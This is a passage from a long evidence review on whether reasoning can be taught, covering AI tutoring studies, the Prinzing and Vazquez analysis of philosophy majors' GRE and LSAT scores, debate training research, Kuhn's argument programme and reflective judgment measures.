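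Lu and colleagues improved their scheme by listing the points a good essay should contain, which works when instructors know the answer. For an essay on an open question, a scheme could require the student to state the main assumption and reply to a serious objection, but it couldn't determine whether the reply succeeds.

### Tests of transfer and delayed learning

Adak and colleagues sorted the same 88 studies of conversational tutors by the strongest claim each could support. In 76, the researchers had evidence at least that the tutoring was good. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) gives an example of such evidence from a trial in British classrooms, where human tutors approved most of the messages drafted by Google's LearnLM without changing them. Only 10 of the 88 measured learning in real people, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention.

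Many of the studies only set out to build or check one part of a tutor, so these counts are not a failure rate. Even among the 34 that measured some effect on a learner or task, though, only one reached the top level. Adak and colleagues conclude that language model tutors can teach, depending on their design and whether students engage with them. In one five-month high school trial they cite, a program chose practice problems to suit each student, and those students did better on an unaided final exam than others who worked through a fixed sequence. Most of the evidence comes from subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

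Research on combining language models with argument maps is at an earlier stage. Crudele and Raffaghelli (2025) did a case study, not meant to generalize, of 17 Italian undergraduates who used maps and ChatGPT together. Nakrowi, Nugraha and Yanti (2025), in *Argument-Mapping Using ChatGPT to Enhance the Quality of Scientific Arguments for Students*, tested students' scientific writing before and after they made maps with ChatGPT's help.

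Argument maps would suit the tutoring loop well because a misplaced box shows what the student has misunderstood, as it did in Twardy's class. A trial could randomly assign students to make maps with or without a language model that explains such mistakes, then months later have them criticise an unfamiliar argument without help.

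## Student records: does a philosophy degree improve reasoning

Most of the courses and trials described so far lasted weeks or months, while a philosophy degree gives students years of practice with arguments. Many American students take one standardized test before college and another at the end. Philosophy students do very well on the later tests, and their departments have long advertised their high average scores on the LSAT and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a general test for admission to graduate school. But people who reason well may be more likely to choose philosophy, in which case they might have scored just as well after studying something else.

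### Who chooses philosophy

In 2010, Livengood and colleagues found that people who had studied philosophy did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test than others with similar amounts of education. In *New Talk*, the cognitive scientist Byrd reports that a replication also found that people with philosophy PhDs were more reflective. For their 2024 review, Prinzing and Vazquez reanalysed Byrd's data on 678 people. Up to master's level, those who had studied philosophy did much better on reflection questions and logic puzzles. But people with philosophy PhDs scored no higher than people with other doctorates or with medical or law degrees. Both groups scored near the top of the scales, which could hide a difference. Scores on puzzles with an answer key are also weak evidence of how well philosophers judge contested cases in their own field.

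Prinzing and Vazquez also gave four trick questions to 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In one, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are now in (second, not first). These students got more right than American adults at any level of education, including those with graduate degrees. They had barely started studying philosophy, so their studies can't explain their scores. But Chapel Hill is a selective university, and Prinzing and Vazquez had no scores from first-week students in its other courses. The result may reflect who gets into Chapel Hill more than who chooses philosophy.

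Thomas Metcalf, a philosopher, tried to separate the effect of teaching from that of selection by comparing averages, and found that philosophy majors rank higher on tests taken after college than intending philosophy majors do on tests taken before it. As Prinzing and Vazquez point out, the two groups are largely different people. The pre-college figures include students who plan to study religion or theology, many students change their minds about their major, and those who transfer from community colleges may never take the SAT. A fair comparison has to follow the same students from before college to after it.

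### The records of 649,511 students

*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) uses surveys that a research institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran between 1990 and 2019. Students filled in one survey at the start of their first year and another at the end of their last. The records cover 649,511 students, including 4,843 philosophy majors, at 804 American colleges and universities.

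Each of the main results covers only some of these students. The institute asked for GRE and LSAT scores only from the 392,858 who graduated between 1994 and 2004, and many of them had taken neither test. The 122,352 who graduated in 2010 or later rated themselves on two scales instead. For "Habits of Mind", they reported how often in the past year they did things such as supporting an opinion with a logical argument. For "Pluralistic Orientation", they rated themselves on strengths such as openness to having their views challenged.

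The records confirm that students who choose philosophy already differ from their peers. The odds of majoring in philosophy rose by 57 percent with each additional standard deviation on the SAT's verbal section, but did not vary significantly with maths scores. Students who rated their habits of mind highly in their first year were also more likely to choose philosophy.

To allow for these differences, Prinzing and Vazquez fitted a regression model, which in simplified form is

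GRE score = college's baseline + a × SAT Verbal + b × SAT Math + c × philosophy

where "philosophy" is 1 for philosophy majors and 0 for everyone else. The number c estimates how far philosophy majors outscore other students with the same SAT scores, after allowing for differences between colleges. For the two self-rating scales, students' first-year answers replace the SAT scores.

| Measure | Philosophy majors | Other majors | Reported effect size | Philosophy's rank |
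|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | No significant difference | | | 30th of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 | 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | | | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | | | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The largest effect is on GRE Verbal, the test that has the least to do with judging arguments. In those years, it consisted of antonyms, analogies, sentences with missing words, and reading comprehension, so students could improve their scores by reading a lot of difficult prose and learning new words. The LSAT is more relevant here because it consists mostly of reasoning questions.

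The rankings are somewhat uncertain because few students in some majors took these tests. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers* noted that pharmacy ranked second on the LSAT, but with a very wide margin of error. The commenter found the comparison between philosophy and all other majors combined much more convincing.

Prinzing and Vazquez checked their results with a second method. They estimated each student's probability of majoring in philosophy, known as a propensity score, from SAT scores, academic self-confidence, sex, race, religion, politics, family income, parents' education and college. Then they weighted the students to make philosophy majors and other majors more alike in these respects. Philosophy majors still scored about 30 points higher on GRE Verbal, 2 points higher on the LSAT, and 0.3 standard deviations higher on each self-rating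 scale.

So the results don't depend on the exact form of the regression. But weighting can only balance measured characteristics, and nobody measured how much students enjoyed arguing. The weighting also left out first-year answers on the two self-rating scales. Philosophy majors rated themselves higher to begin with, which may be why the effects on those scales rose to 0.3.

### The size of the effect

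An effect size of 0.48 for a gap of 33 points implies a standard deviation of 69 points (33 / 0.48), but the standard deviation among everyone who took GRE Verbal in those years was about 110. Similarly, an effect size of 0.35 for a gap of two points on the LSAT implies a standard deviation of 5.7 points (2 / 0.35), while LSAT scores usually have a standard deviation of about 10.

Prinzing and Vazquez don't specify which standard deviation they used, but it was probably the residual one, which is the spread that remains after the model has predicted each student's score. They calculated the adjusted averages with a software package called emmeans. R Documentation's *eff_size*, the manual page for the package's effect-size function, leaves the choice of standard deviation to the user, warns that practitioners disagree about it, and uses the residual one in its examples. If the model's predictions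 correlate at .78 with actual GRE scores, the residual standard deviation is

110 × √(1 − 0.78²) = 69

which matches. A correlation that high is plausible. Angoff and Johnson (1988), in *A Study of the Differential Impact of Curriculum on Aptitude Test Scores*, followed 22,923 students from the SAT to the GRE four or five years later and found extremely high correlations between the two.

Dividing by the ordinary standard deviations gives 33 / 110 = 0.30 for GRE Verbal and 2 / 10 = 0.20 for the LSAT. These figures are better for comparison with other studies. An effect of 0.30 would move an average student to the 62nd percentile, while 0.48 would move them to the 68th.

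Angoff and Johnson also compared fields of study after adjusting for SAT scores. A student's field had little effect on GRE Verbal, a moderate effect on the analytical section the GRE had at the time, and a fairly large effect on GRE Quantitative, where students in mathematical fields did best. They sorted students into only four broad groups of subjects, and few students choose philosophy, so an advantage specific to philosophy would barely change its group's average. Their findings are therefore consistent with the later result.

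### How an imperfect first test leaves selection in place

Adjusting for SAT scores would remove the whole initial difference in verbal ability only if the SAT measured that ability perfectly. Suppose future philosophy majors average 560 on SAT Verbal and other students average 510. This gap is realistic because, if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a 57 percent increase in odds implies a lead of about ln(1.57) = 0.45 standard deviations, or roughly 50 points.

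Now take one student from each group, both with a score of 600. Each probably had some good luck, but the future philosopher needed less of it, because 600 is closer to her group's average. If the test has a reliability of .80, the best estimate of each student's true level is

group average + 0.80 × (score − group average)

| | Future philosophy major | Other student |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 560 | 510 |
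| SAT Verbal score | 600 | 600 |
| Estimated true level | 592 | 582 |

The adjustment treats these two students as equals, but the philosopher is probably 10 points better before her first class. Even if neither learns anything in college, she will still tend to do better on the GRE, and philosophy will look like the cause. This is regression to the mean, as in the first English trial of P4C, except that here it makes the group that started ahead look better.

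The bias equals the initial gap multiplied by (1 − the SAT's reliability). With a gap of 50 points, it would be 5 points at a reliability of .90, 10 at .80 and 20 at .60. The bias would account for all 33 points only if the SAT's reliability were about .34, and a test that unreliable could not predict GRE scores as well as the SAT does. Measurement error therefore probably explains some but not all of the GRE advantage. Subtracting 10 points, the bias at a reliability of .80, leaves 23 points, an effect size of about 0.21.

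Students reported their own SAT scores, and misreporting makes the scores less reliable even if it is equally common in every major. Adjusting for them therefore removes even less of the lead that philosophy students started with. In the discussion at Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills*, the philosopher Chris Surprenant says that students often exaggerate their academic records, but he thinks this matters only if philosophy students misreport more than others, which overlooks the loss of reliability.

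Philosophy majors may also differ in ways that affect how fast they improve. Someone who likes analyzing arguments might get better at it in any major. A commenter on Daily Nous' *The Benefits of Studying Philosophy* therefore suggests comparing students who stay in philosophy with those who start in it and switch. Both groups would have started with an interest in philosophy, but some students leave because they are struggling, so the comparison would need to adjust for grades.

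### Logical reasoning and the choice to take the test

Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge a more specific problem with the LSAT result. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so adjusting for SAT scores may not remove a difference in that skill. A small extra lead in logic would be enough to explain the result. Suppose each standard deviation on the SAT predicts 0.8 standard deviations on the LSAT. The philosophers' SAT lead of 0.45 then predicts an LSAT lead of 0.36. If they would have led by 0.56 had they taken the LSAT as freshmen, the adjustment would leave 0.20, the whole reported gap. Philosophy may well attract people whose lead in logic is that much larger than their lead in verbal skill.

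The LSAT effect is also small compared with that of the Princeton mapping seminar, for which a fair estimate was 0.4 to 0.5 after one semester. The comparison is rough because Princeton students probably vary less than LSAT takers in general, which makes effect sizes larger, and because most people prepare for the real LSAT, which may narrow the gaps between majors. Still, if a whole philosophy degree adds at most 0.2, time spent on philosophy in general may improve this skill less than the same time spent analysing arguments with close feedback.

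Another possible source of bias is that most students take neither the GRE nor the LSAT. If only the best philosophy students took these tests, but average students in other majors also did, philosophy would seem to improve reasoning more than it does. Prinzing and Vazquez checked whether high SAT scores raised the odds of taking either test more for philosophy majors than for other students, and found no sign of this. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely as other students to take the LSAT, which is some evidence that those who took it weren't a small elite.

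However, this check is for a kind of selection that the main analysis already accounts for, at least partly, by comparing students with the same SAT scores. Selection on something the SAT doesn't measure is a greater danger. For example, two philosophy majors might both have scored 600, but one now gets top marks in logic while the other struggles. If only the first takes the LSAT, and students in other majors take it whatever their marks, philosophy will seem to have taught more than it did. SAT scores wouldn't reveal this, so it would be more informative to compare the college grades of students who did and didn't take the LSAT.

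### Self-rated habits

The self-ratings avoid one of these problems, because students answered the same questions at the start and end of college. But they measure what students say they do, and philosophy courses teach students that they should support opinions with arguments and welcome challenges. A student who has learned this may rate herself higher even if her habits have changed little.

*The impact of philosophy education on intellectual traits*, an earlier analysis of these surveys by Prinzing and Vazquez, includes graphs for the individual questions. Justin Fisher went through them in a discussion at Daily Nous and found that on most questions, philosophy majors started higher and then improved about as much as other students. Much of their extra growth came from a few habits, such as revising papers and seeking feedback. They also kept asking questions in class, while other students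 asked fewer over time. They started out ahead of other students in looking up scientific research but ended up behind them.

Another commenter replied that the overall scale still showed significantly more growth among philosophy majors, and that the scale measures what students did in the past year rather than what they are inclined to do. The reply supports the statistical result, but it weakens the claim that philosophy students develop lasting habits. They write more essays than engineering students and so have more occasions to revise one, which means their higher scores may reflect their coursework instead. The institute could test this by asking the same questions a few years after graduation.

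Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers* that the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for philosophers in the United States, paid for the research. They also published the code for their analysis, so others can check it.

### Single courses with a comparison group

Studies of single philosophy courses have been less favourable. Prinzing and Vazquez describe a 2014 study by Burke and colleagues in which philosophy students scored higher than psychology students in critical thinking at both the start and the end of a semester, but neither group improved. Two older studies had conflicting results. Claudia Ortiz's 2007 meta-analysis of 52 studies did not find that philosophy courses improved critical thinking more than other courses did, though argument mapping produced substantially larger gains.

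These results are compatible with the whole degree improving reasoning. If a major consists of ten courses and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, each course adds about 0.03. A simple trial would need around 35,000 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. But the single-course studies are evidence that an ordinary introduction to philosophy does not make students much better at reasoning.

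A course may change how students approach questions even if their test scores stay the same. In 2023 Kerem Oktar and colleagues asked 137 students in an introductory ethics course and 62 psychology students for their views on 12 disputed moral questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong. Over the semester, the ethics students changed their views more than the psychology students did, and came to report relying less on intuition and more on analysis. Prinzing and Vazquez found in the same data that neither group became more open-minded about evidence. The students had chosen their courses, so the ethics course may not have caused these differences. Nobody could mark the new views as right or wrong, so the changes don't show that the students reasoned better.

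Prinzing and Vazquez describe a study by Alejandro Farieta and Marcos Delprato of Colombian students training to be schoolteachers. Those who had studied philosophy did better on a critical reading test than others with similar propensity scores. The test involved reconstructing and evaluating the arguments in a text, which is close to what students practise in philosophy classes, so the result is evidence of fairly near transfer. Unmeasured differences between the students could again explain some of the advantage.

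### Better designs

Prinzing and Vazquez propose giving students the same reasoning test at the start and end of college. If both tests used LSAT questions, researchers could measure how far ahead in logic philosophy majors were as freshmen instead of estimating it from SAT scores. They could also directly compare the average gains of philosophy majors and other students, and random error in the first test would not bias that comparison. They would still have to assume that the two groups would have improved equally without philosophy.

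They also propose looking for a dose-response relationship, in which students who take more philosophy improve more. If ten courses add 0.3 standard deviations, a minor of five courses might add about 0.15. No difference between majors and minors would suggest either that a few courses provide all the benefit or that selection produced it. A steady increase would be harder to interpret, because the keenest students take the most courses. A better comparison would use differences that students didn't choose, such as when a college changes how many philosophy courses it requires of everyone.

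Only random assignment would remove the selection problem. At Daily Nous, the philosopher David Wallace suggested offering likely philosophy majors a large sum, such as $50,000, to accept a coin toss. Students who got heads would never take another philosophy course, and those who got tails could do as they liked. Researchers would compare the groups after three years. If the true effect is 0.3, researchers adjust for SAT scores, and everyone in the tails group completes the major, about 140 students would be enough, at a cost of $7 million. If only half of the tails group completed the major, the average effect would halve, and the experiment would need four times as many students and cost about $28 million.

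Wallace's cheaper idea was to pay students to sign up for an introductory course until it was oversubscribed, then draw lots for the places. The effect of an ordinary introductory course is probably too small for such a lottery to detect. An intensive course would be more suitable, and some, like the Princeton seminar, already have more applicants than places. If Princeton had assigned its places by lottery, and the true effect on the LSAT questions was 0.4, around 200 applicants would have been enough to detect it.

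## Debate training: school records and experiments at tournaments

People who join a debating team probably enjoyed arguing already, like people who choose philosophy. But debate gives researchers two ways to reduce this selection bias. Many students debate in some school years and not in others, so researchers can compare each student's results with and without debate. Some tournaments assign speakers to sides at random, so each round is a small experiment on how arguing for a view affects what the speaker believes.

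### What debaters practise

In policy debate, a common format in American schools, teams of two spend a school year on one topic, such as immigration or arms sales. According to Education Next's *Resolved*, students read social science research and other demanding non-fiction, judge how far to trust each source, and write policy proposals backed by evidence. At tournaments they present a proposal or oppose one, cross-examine the other team, and answer documents they have never seen. A debate lasts 75 to 90 minutes. Over a season, teams usually have to argue both sides.

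Education Next's *Making the Case for Student Debate Leagues* mentions that speakers use shorthand and arrows to keep track of the points. Suppose one team claims that free buses would reduce traffic, and the other replies that most of the new passengers would otherwise have walked. A debater notes both points and draws an arrow between them. The page works like a rough argument map, in which a claim without an arrow is unanswered. Judges often treat such a claim as conceded, so debaters learn to answer every claim.

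Most international university tournaments use the British Parliamentary format. Speakers learn the topic and their side 15 minutes before the debate starts, so they have to build a case from what they already know.

### Boston students with and without debate

Schueler and Larned, in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going* (2023), used the records of 3,515 students who joined a Boston Debate League team between 2007 and 2017. Most debated for only one year. The debaters had better attendance and higher elementary school reading scores than classmates who never joined, so comparing the two groups directly would have overstated the effect of debate.

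Instead, the researchers compared each student's test scores in years with and without debate. In simplified form, their model is

reading score = student's usual level + b × debate

where "debate" is 1 in a year when the student debates and 0 in other years. Suppose Ana scores 0.30 standard deviations below average without debate and 0.15 below with it, while Ben scores 0.50 above average without debate and 0.61 above with it. Ana gained 0.15 and Ben 0.11, so b is 0.13. Ben is the better reader, but this doesn't affect b because it raises his scores in every year. The same is true of family background and any other trait that stays constant.

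The actual estimate for reading and language was also 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 55th percentile. Schueler and Larned equate it with 68 percent of a year's learning in ninth grade. The percentage is high because, by this comparison, ninth graders improve by only 0.19 standard deviations in a year (0.13 / 0.68).

Students gained 0.10 on questions about comprehension and analysis, such as finding the evidence for a claim, and 0.06 on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. This fits with students learning to handle arguments, although the difference between the two gains is small. Maths scores hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the gains arose because students joined debate in years when school was going well.

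The method can't remove influences that changed when a student joined. A fifteen-year-old who becomes interested in politics may start reading newspapers and join the debating team in the same year, and the newspapers alone might improve her reading. Starting high school could also matter, since the typical debater joined in ninth grade, but excluding everyone who joined that year made no meaningful difference to the results. Students attended 1.7 percent more school days in their debate years, which may mean that other parts of their lives were going well too, though Brookings' *How Competitive Debate Can Improve Public Education* reports no significant effect on attendance.

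Another source of error makes debate look less useful than it is. If a student keeps her new skills after leaving the team, her later scores count as results without debate, which narrows the gap between scores with and without it.

Students in the bottom quarter of readers in elementary school gained the most, 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the strongest readers. Regression to the mean could exaggerate this difference if the scores used to sort students were also included in the scores for their years without debate. Either way, 0.10 is the better guide for people who already read well.

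A student graduates only once, so Schueler and Larned needed a different comparison for graduation and college. They chose similar students at schools without debate teams:

| Outcome | Debaters | Comparison students |
|---|---|---|
| Finished high school within five years | 80% | 68% |
| Enrolled in college within two years of expected graduation | 53% | 41% |

These results are weaker evidence because the debaters had volunteered for evening and weekend tournaments, while the comparison group included many students who would never have done so. A gain of 0.13 in reading also seems too small to produce a 12-point rise in graduation. Debate may have helped in other ways, for example by taking students to college campuses, but Education Next acknowledges that selection could explain some or all of the difference.

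Even if debate caused the reading gain, students may have learned about their topic as well as how to argue. Wexler, in *Could Debate Help Struggling Students Succeed?*, points out that they spent a year on one topic, and doubts that classroom debates on topics students barely know would help as much. Willingham's point about knowledge applies here too.

### The 44 percent claim and a newer review

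Supporters of debate have long cited a 1999 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and colleagues, which found a "44% increase" in critical thinking. *Debate as an Educational Tool* (2013) says the meta-analysis covered 17 studies of communication training. The training included public speaking as well as debate, and the 44 percent figure is for all of it combined.

Nor does it mean that test scores rose by 44 percent. In studies that followed students over time, the correlation between training and critical thinking was .18. Allen and colleagues converted this into a pair of success rates, using a method that places half the correlation on each side of 50 percent:

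- With training: 50% + 9% = 59%
- Without training: 50% − 9% = 41%

A success rate of 59 percent is 44 percent higher than one of 41 percent, where "success" means roughly being in the top half of all students. A correlation of .18 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.37, close to the average of 0.34 that Abrami and colleagues found for critical thinking courses. On the CCTST, with a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect of 0.37 would raise a student's score of 18.5 by 1.8 points, or 10 percent.

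Competitive speech and debate showed the largest gains of any training in the meta-analysis. DebateUS's *Debate Is the One Thing a Machine Can't Do for a Student* still credits debate with the largest critical thinking gains of any communication format ever studied. But students usually choose to join a debating team, so the ranking doesn't show that debate is the best training.

Newer research has not settled the matter. Carvalho and Queiroz e Melo (2026), in *Benefits of Student Debate in Upper Secondary Education*, reviewed 56 studies from 1999 to 2023 and concluded that the studies strengthen the case for debate. More than half were qualitative or theoretical, six were quasi-experiments, and the review lists no randomized trials. It counts how many studies reported each benefit instead of pooling effect sizes. Five reported better critical thinking, but one of these was the 1999 meta-analysis.

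The review also selected studies that assessed benefits, so it is a poor guide to how often debate does nothing or causes harm. Even so, four studies described problems for girls, including expectations that discouraged them from taking part. The review does not include Schueler and Larned's study, which has a stronger design than most of the studies it includes.

### Beliefs that follow the assigned side

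Better arguers are not necessarily better judges of what is true. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied this by surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The debaters argued about 19 topics. The tournaments assigned sides at random, so any average difference in belief between the sides should come from the assignment.

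Debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, again after their 15 minutes of preparation, and again after the hour-long debate, before they knew who had won. The survey measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs:** how likely they thought it was that a relevant statement was true. In a debate on free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British people polled thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
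- **Confidence:** how likely they thought it was that the side in favour would win most of the other debates on the same topic. This left out their own debate, so they were judging the case, not their own skill.
- **Attitudes:** how they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one linked to the topic.

The first two questions rewarded accuracy. Debaters could win a prize, and their chance of winning it was

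1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

where the outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it wasn't. As with the Brier score, people do best on average by stating what they really believe. These are the gaps between the two sides, where a positive number means that each side leaned towards the view it had to defend:

| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points |
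| Confidence | 5.9 points (6.9 online) | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Charity, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps (could be chance) | 0.20 steps |

Before the debate, the effect sizes for factual beliefs and confidence were 0.26 and 0.23. If both sides moved equally, as a comparison with the judges suggests, a gap of seven points means that each moved by about 3.5 points. The bias is modest, about a fifth of the average effect in the laboratory experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed, but it appeared within 15 minutes in people who knew their side had been assigned at random.

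Hearing the opposition didn't remove the gap. None of the changes during the debate was statistically significant, although the study could have missed a modest one. In the online tournaments, debaters could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, compared with 2.8 before, so they had been listening. When they answered factual questions again the next day, the gap was still 80 percent as large as just after the debates.

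Larger rewards made no clear difference either. At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly varied the prize between €5 and €50. The gap in factual beliefs stayed about the same, and the gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, though that drop could be due to chance. But even the larger prize gave debaters little reason to correct themselves. Judges, who had no side to defend, won it only slightly more often, so the bias cost a debater about €2 on average.

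Experience may help with some judgments. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among more experienced debaters and 10 among the rest, but confidence was equally biased in both groups. Debaters who are less easily swayed may keep debating longer, so years of practice may not have caused the difference.

The bias seems to come partly from preparation. Debaters thought of almost one more argument on average for their own side than for the other, and apparently didn't account for having searched harder for those. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44 percent of the shift in confidence but only 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs. The online judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the size of the bias fairly well, so knowing about it may not be enough to prevent it.

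### Kuhn's programme of argument with peers

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn developed a slower form of debate for schools. In her main study, she and her colleagues followed pupils at an American middle school for three years from the age of 11 or 12. They randomly chose two of three classes for the debate programme. The third class spent the same number of hours in philosophy lessons, where pupils had teacher-led discussions and wrote 14 essays a year, compared with 4 in the debate classes.

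Pupils in the programme spent about 13 lessons on each topic, such as whether parents should be allowed to teach their children at home:

1. They chose a side and met others who agreed with them. Together they ranked their reasons and prepared for objections.
2. In pairs, they argued by online chat with six opposing pairs, one per lesson. While waiting for replies, they reread the exchange and wrote down how they could improve an argument.
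3. They reviewed the exchanges and held a debate with the whole class.
4. They went through an argument map of the debate, which gained points for good rebuttals and lost points for unwarranted assumptions. Then each pupil wrote an essay.

Late in the first year, pupils also began receiving short answers to factual questions about the topic, and they gradually took over writing the questions.

The test was an essay, written alone, on a topic the class had not covered. At the end of the third year, the researchers counted how many pupils criticised the opposing view, and how many admitted a weakness in their own view or a strength in the other:

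| Essay topic | What the essay included | Programme | Comparison class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' pay | Criticism of the opposing view | 79% | 29% |
| Teachers' pay | A point against the pupil's own side | 30% | 0% |
| Assisted dying | Criticism of the opposing view | 73% | 29% |
| Assisted dying | A point against the pupil's own side | 30% | 18% |

At the start, 35 percent of each group had criticised the opposing view on teachers' pay. The gains made by pupils in the programme therefore seem to have carried over from online chats to essays, and from practised topics to new ones. A smaller study of the next year's pupils found a similar difference after two years (73 percent against 38 percent).

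The random choice was between only three classes, so one unusual class or teacher could account for part of the difference. The programme also combined many elements, and the study can't separate their effects. Still, the comparison class had more practice at writing essays, so this was a tougher test than a comparison with ordinary lessons.

Ricco's *Argumentative Reasoning* (2025) reviews other studies of the same method. Some found improvements after as little as five weeks, and some found that skills carried over between social and scientific topics.

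Scoring essays by the kinds of argument they contain doesn't show whether pupils reached better conclusions. Criticising the opposing view helps people win as well as find the truth, so admitting points against one's own side is better evidence of an interest in the truth. The results for these admissions were less consistent. The 12-point difference on assisted dying could easily be due to chance.

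### Finding the truth and winning

Ricco contrasts deliberative argument, in which people test opposing views to find out which is right, with eristic argument, in which they only want to win. Both give people reasons to research a topic and anticipate objections. The aims conflict when someone finds a flaw in her own case. She should tell the others and become less confident if she wants the truth, but she may do better to keep quiet if she wants to win.

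Arguing an assigned side has mixed effects. In the tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose politics matched a topic's proposition and those whose politics didn't was 4.6 points before the debates and 1.4 after. Many speakers had just argued against their own politics, which may have made them less attached to those politics, though the gap may have narrowed by chance. But arguing for an assigned side also biased speakers towards that side.

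Arguing both sides might cancel that bias. The tournament experiments don't test this, because speakers argued only one side of each topic. Researchers could test it by having debaters switch sides and repeat the debate before the final survey. Learning to consider the other side may not require a tournament. After a short high school course that Perkins (2019) tested, students paid much more attention to opposing arguments, which they had neglected most beforehand.

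Removing the competition from debate might also help. Schwardmann and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to discussions in which people are trying to agree. But Ricco notes that agreement is a poor goal in itself, because people can reach it too early and for bad reasons.

Trainees could also take turns as judges, who hear the best case each side can make and have no reason to hide the flaws in either. At the online tournaments, judges gave slightly more accurate answers than debaters, but this is weak evidence that judging helps, since the judges may also have known more. A fair test would randomly assign equally experienced people to speak or to judge, then compare their beliefs after the same debate.

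## Interviews and experiments with people who reason about open questions

Ill-structured problems have no agreed method or answer key, so researchers who study how people reason about them can't mark the conclusions right or wrong. Kuhn, for example, counted the kinds of argument in her pupils' essays about assisted dying. Some researchers score how well people support a view, whatever the view is. Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, asked students about current social and political issues and scored the quality of their arguments. Others ask for something specific, such as evidence or an objection, and check whether people can supply it. Researchers can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions, and see whether people's answers change. If they do, some of the answers must be unreliable, even if nobody knows which.

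### One question at three levels

Reflective judgment means treating knowledge as uncertain while still holding that some conclusions are better supported than others. *Reflective Judgment* (King and Kitchener, 2004) describes 25 years of research on it, most of which used an hour-long interview about four controversial problems. One problem is whether the ancient Egyptians built the pyramids alone. Most historians think they did, but some writers have claimed they lacked the knowledge and tools. The interviewer asks what the person believes and why, how sure they are, whether one view is right and the other wrong, and how experts can disagree.

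King and Kitchener sort the answers into seven stages and group them into three levels. The low-level answer below is invented, and the other two paraphrase what people said in interviews.

| Stages | View of knowledge | Answer about the pyramids |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Questions have certain answers, which authorities know or will find | My teacher said the Egyptians built them, so they did. |
| 4–5 | Some things are uncertain, so what people conclude depends on their own perspective | We will never know, because nobody alive today was there. |
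| 6–7 | Some things are uncertain, but evidence can make one answer more reasonable than another | It is very probable that the Egyptians built them. |

People at both the middle and high levels understand that nobody can be certain. Those at the middle level take this as a reason not to rank the two views, while those at the high level still rank them by how well they fit the evidence.

The steps between neighbouring stages are smaller. *The Reflective Judgment Stages*, a summary from King and Kitchener's 1994 book, gives a sample answer for each stage. The person at stage 5 says that other theories could be as true as their own but rest on different evidence. The person at stage 6 talks about being more or less sure, and about being sure enough to take a stand. The person at stage 7 also judges arguments by how consistently someone argues across topics.

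Few people reason at only one stage, so raters can record up to three for each problem. If a person's answer is mostly at stage 4 with some signs of stage 5, the rater counts the main stage twice, which gives (4 + 4 + 5) / 3 = 4.33. The final score is an average across problems and raters.

### Typical scores and what they leave out

King and Kitchener report these averages from 25 studies with more than 1,500 people:

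| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| High school students | 3.2 |
| First-year college students | 3.6 |
| Final-year college students | 4.0 |
| New graduate students | 4.6 |
| Advanced doctoral students | 5.3 |
| Adults outside education, no degree | 3.6 |
| Adults outside education, with a degree | 4.3 |

The typical student therefore leaves college accepting that some questions are uncertain, but without a consistent way to decide between the answers. Part of the rise across the table is probably a selection effect, because people who reason well stay in education longer. But King and Kitchener followed 80 people for ten years and interviewed 53 of them at the end. Those who began as high school students rose from 2.77 to 5.29, and those who began in college rose from 3.76 to 5.05. Selection can't explain these gains, because they compare the same people over time. Almost all of them went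 to college, though, so the study can't separate the effect of education from that of growing older.

The scores measure how people support their conclusions, not whether the conclusions are true, so someone can weigh the evidence carefully and still be wrong about the pyramids. The scoring may also penalise a sensible answer. If the evidence is evenly balanced, "nobody can tell" is the right conclusion, but a person who says so without explaining why will sound like someone at stage 4.

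Scores also depend on how much help people get. People score about one stage higher on a later written test, where they rate and rank ready-made statements instead of producing their own answers. The test includes some impressive-sounding nonsense to catch people who choose statements for their vocabulary. People also did better than in the ordinary interview after they had seen model answers and had two weeks to think about them. King and Kitchener therefore regard the interview as a measure of what people do without support, and a low estimate of what they can do. The unsupported score may be more relevant for a researcher who reads papers alone.

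A training programme would need several problems to assess any one trainee, because scores on two of the problems typically correlate at only about .45. The whole interview is more consistent, with a reliability in the low .80s.

### Six weeks of training

The high school students in the ten-year study improved by about a quarter of a stage per year. At that rate, they would gain about 0.03 of a stage in six weeks, so a short course would have to speed up development greatly to make a visible difference.

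The Galway trial that compared argument maps with outlines included a test of reflective judgment. Students answered seven open questions about real-world problems before the six-week course, just after it and six months later. Trained scorers rated how complex the ideas in each answer were and how well the student connected them. Over the course, the average score rose from 3.56 to 3.66 in the mapping group and from 3.42 to 3.60 in the outline group, and fell from 2.92 to 2.85 in the group with no training. The standard deviation was about 1, and differences this small could easily be chance. Six months later the averages were 3.65, 4.12 and 3.27, but only 40 students took that test, and again the differences could be chance.

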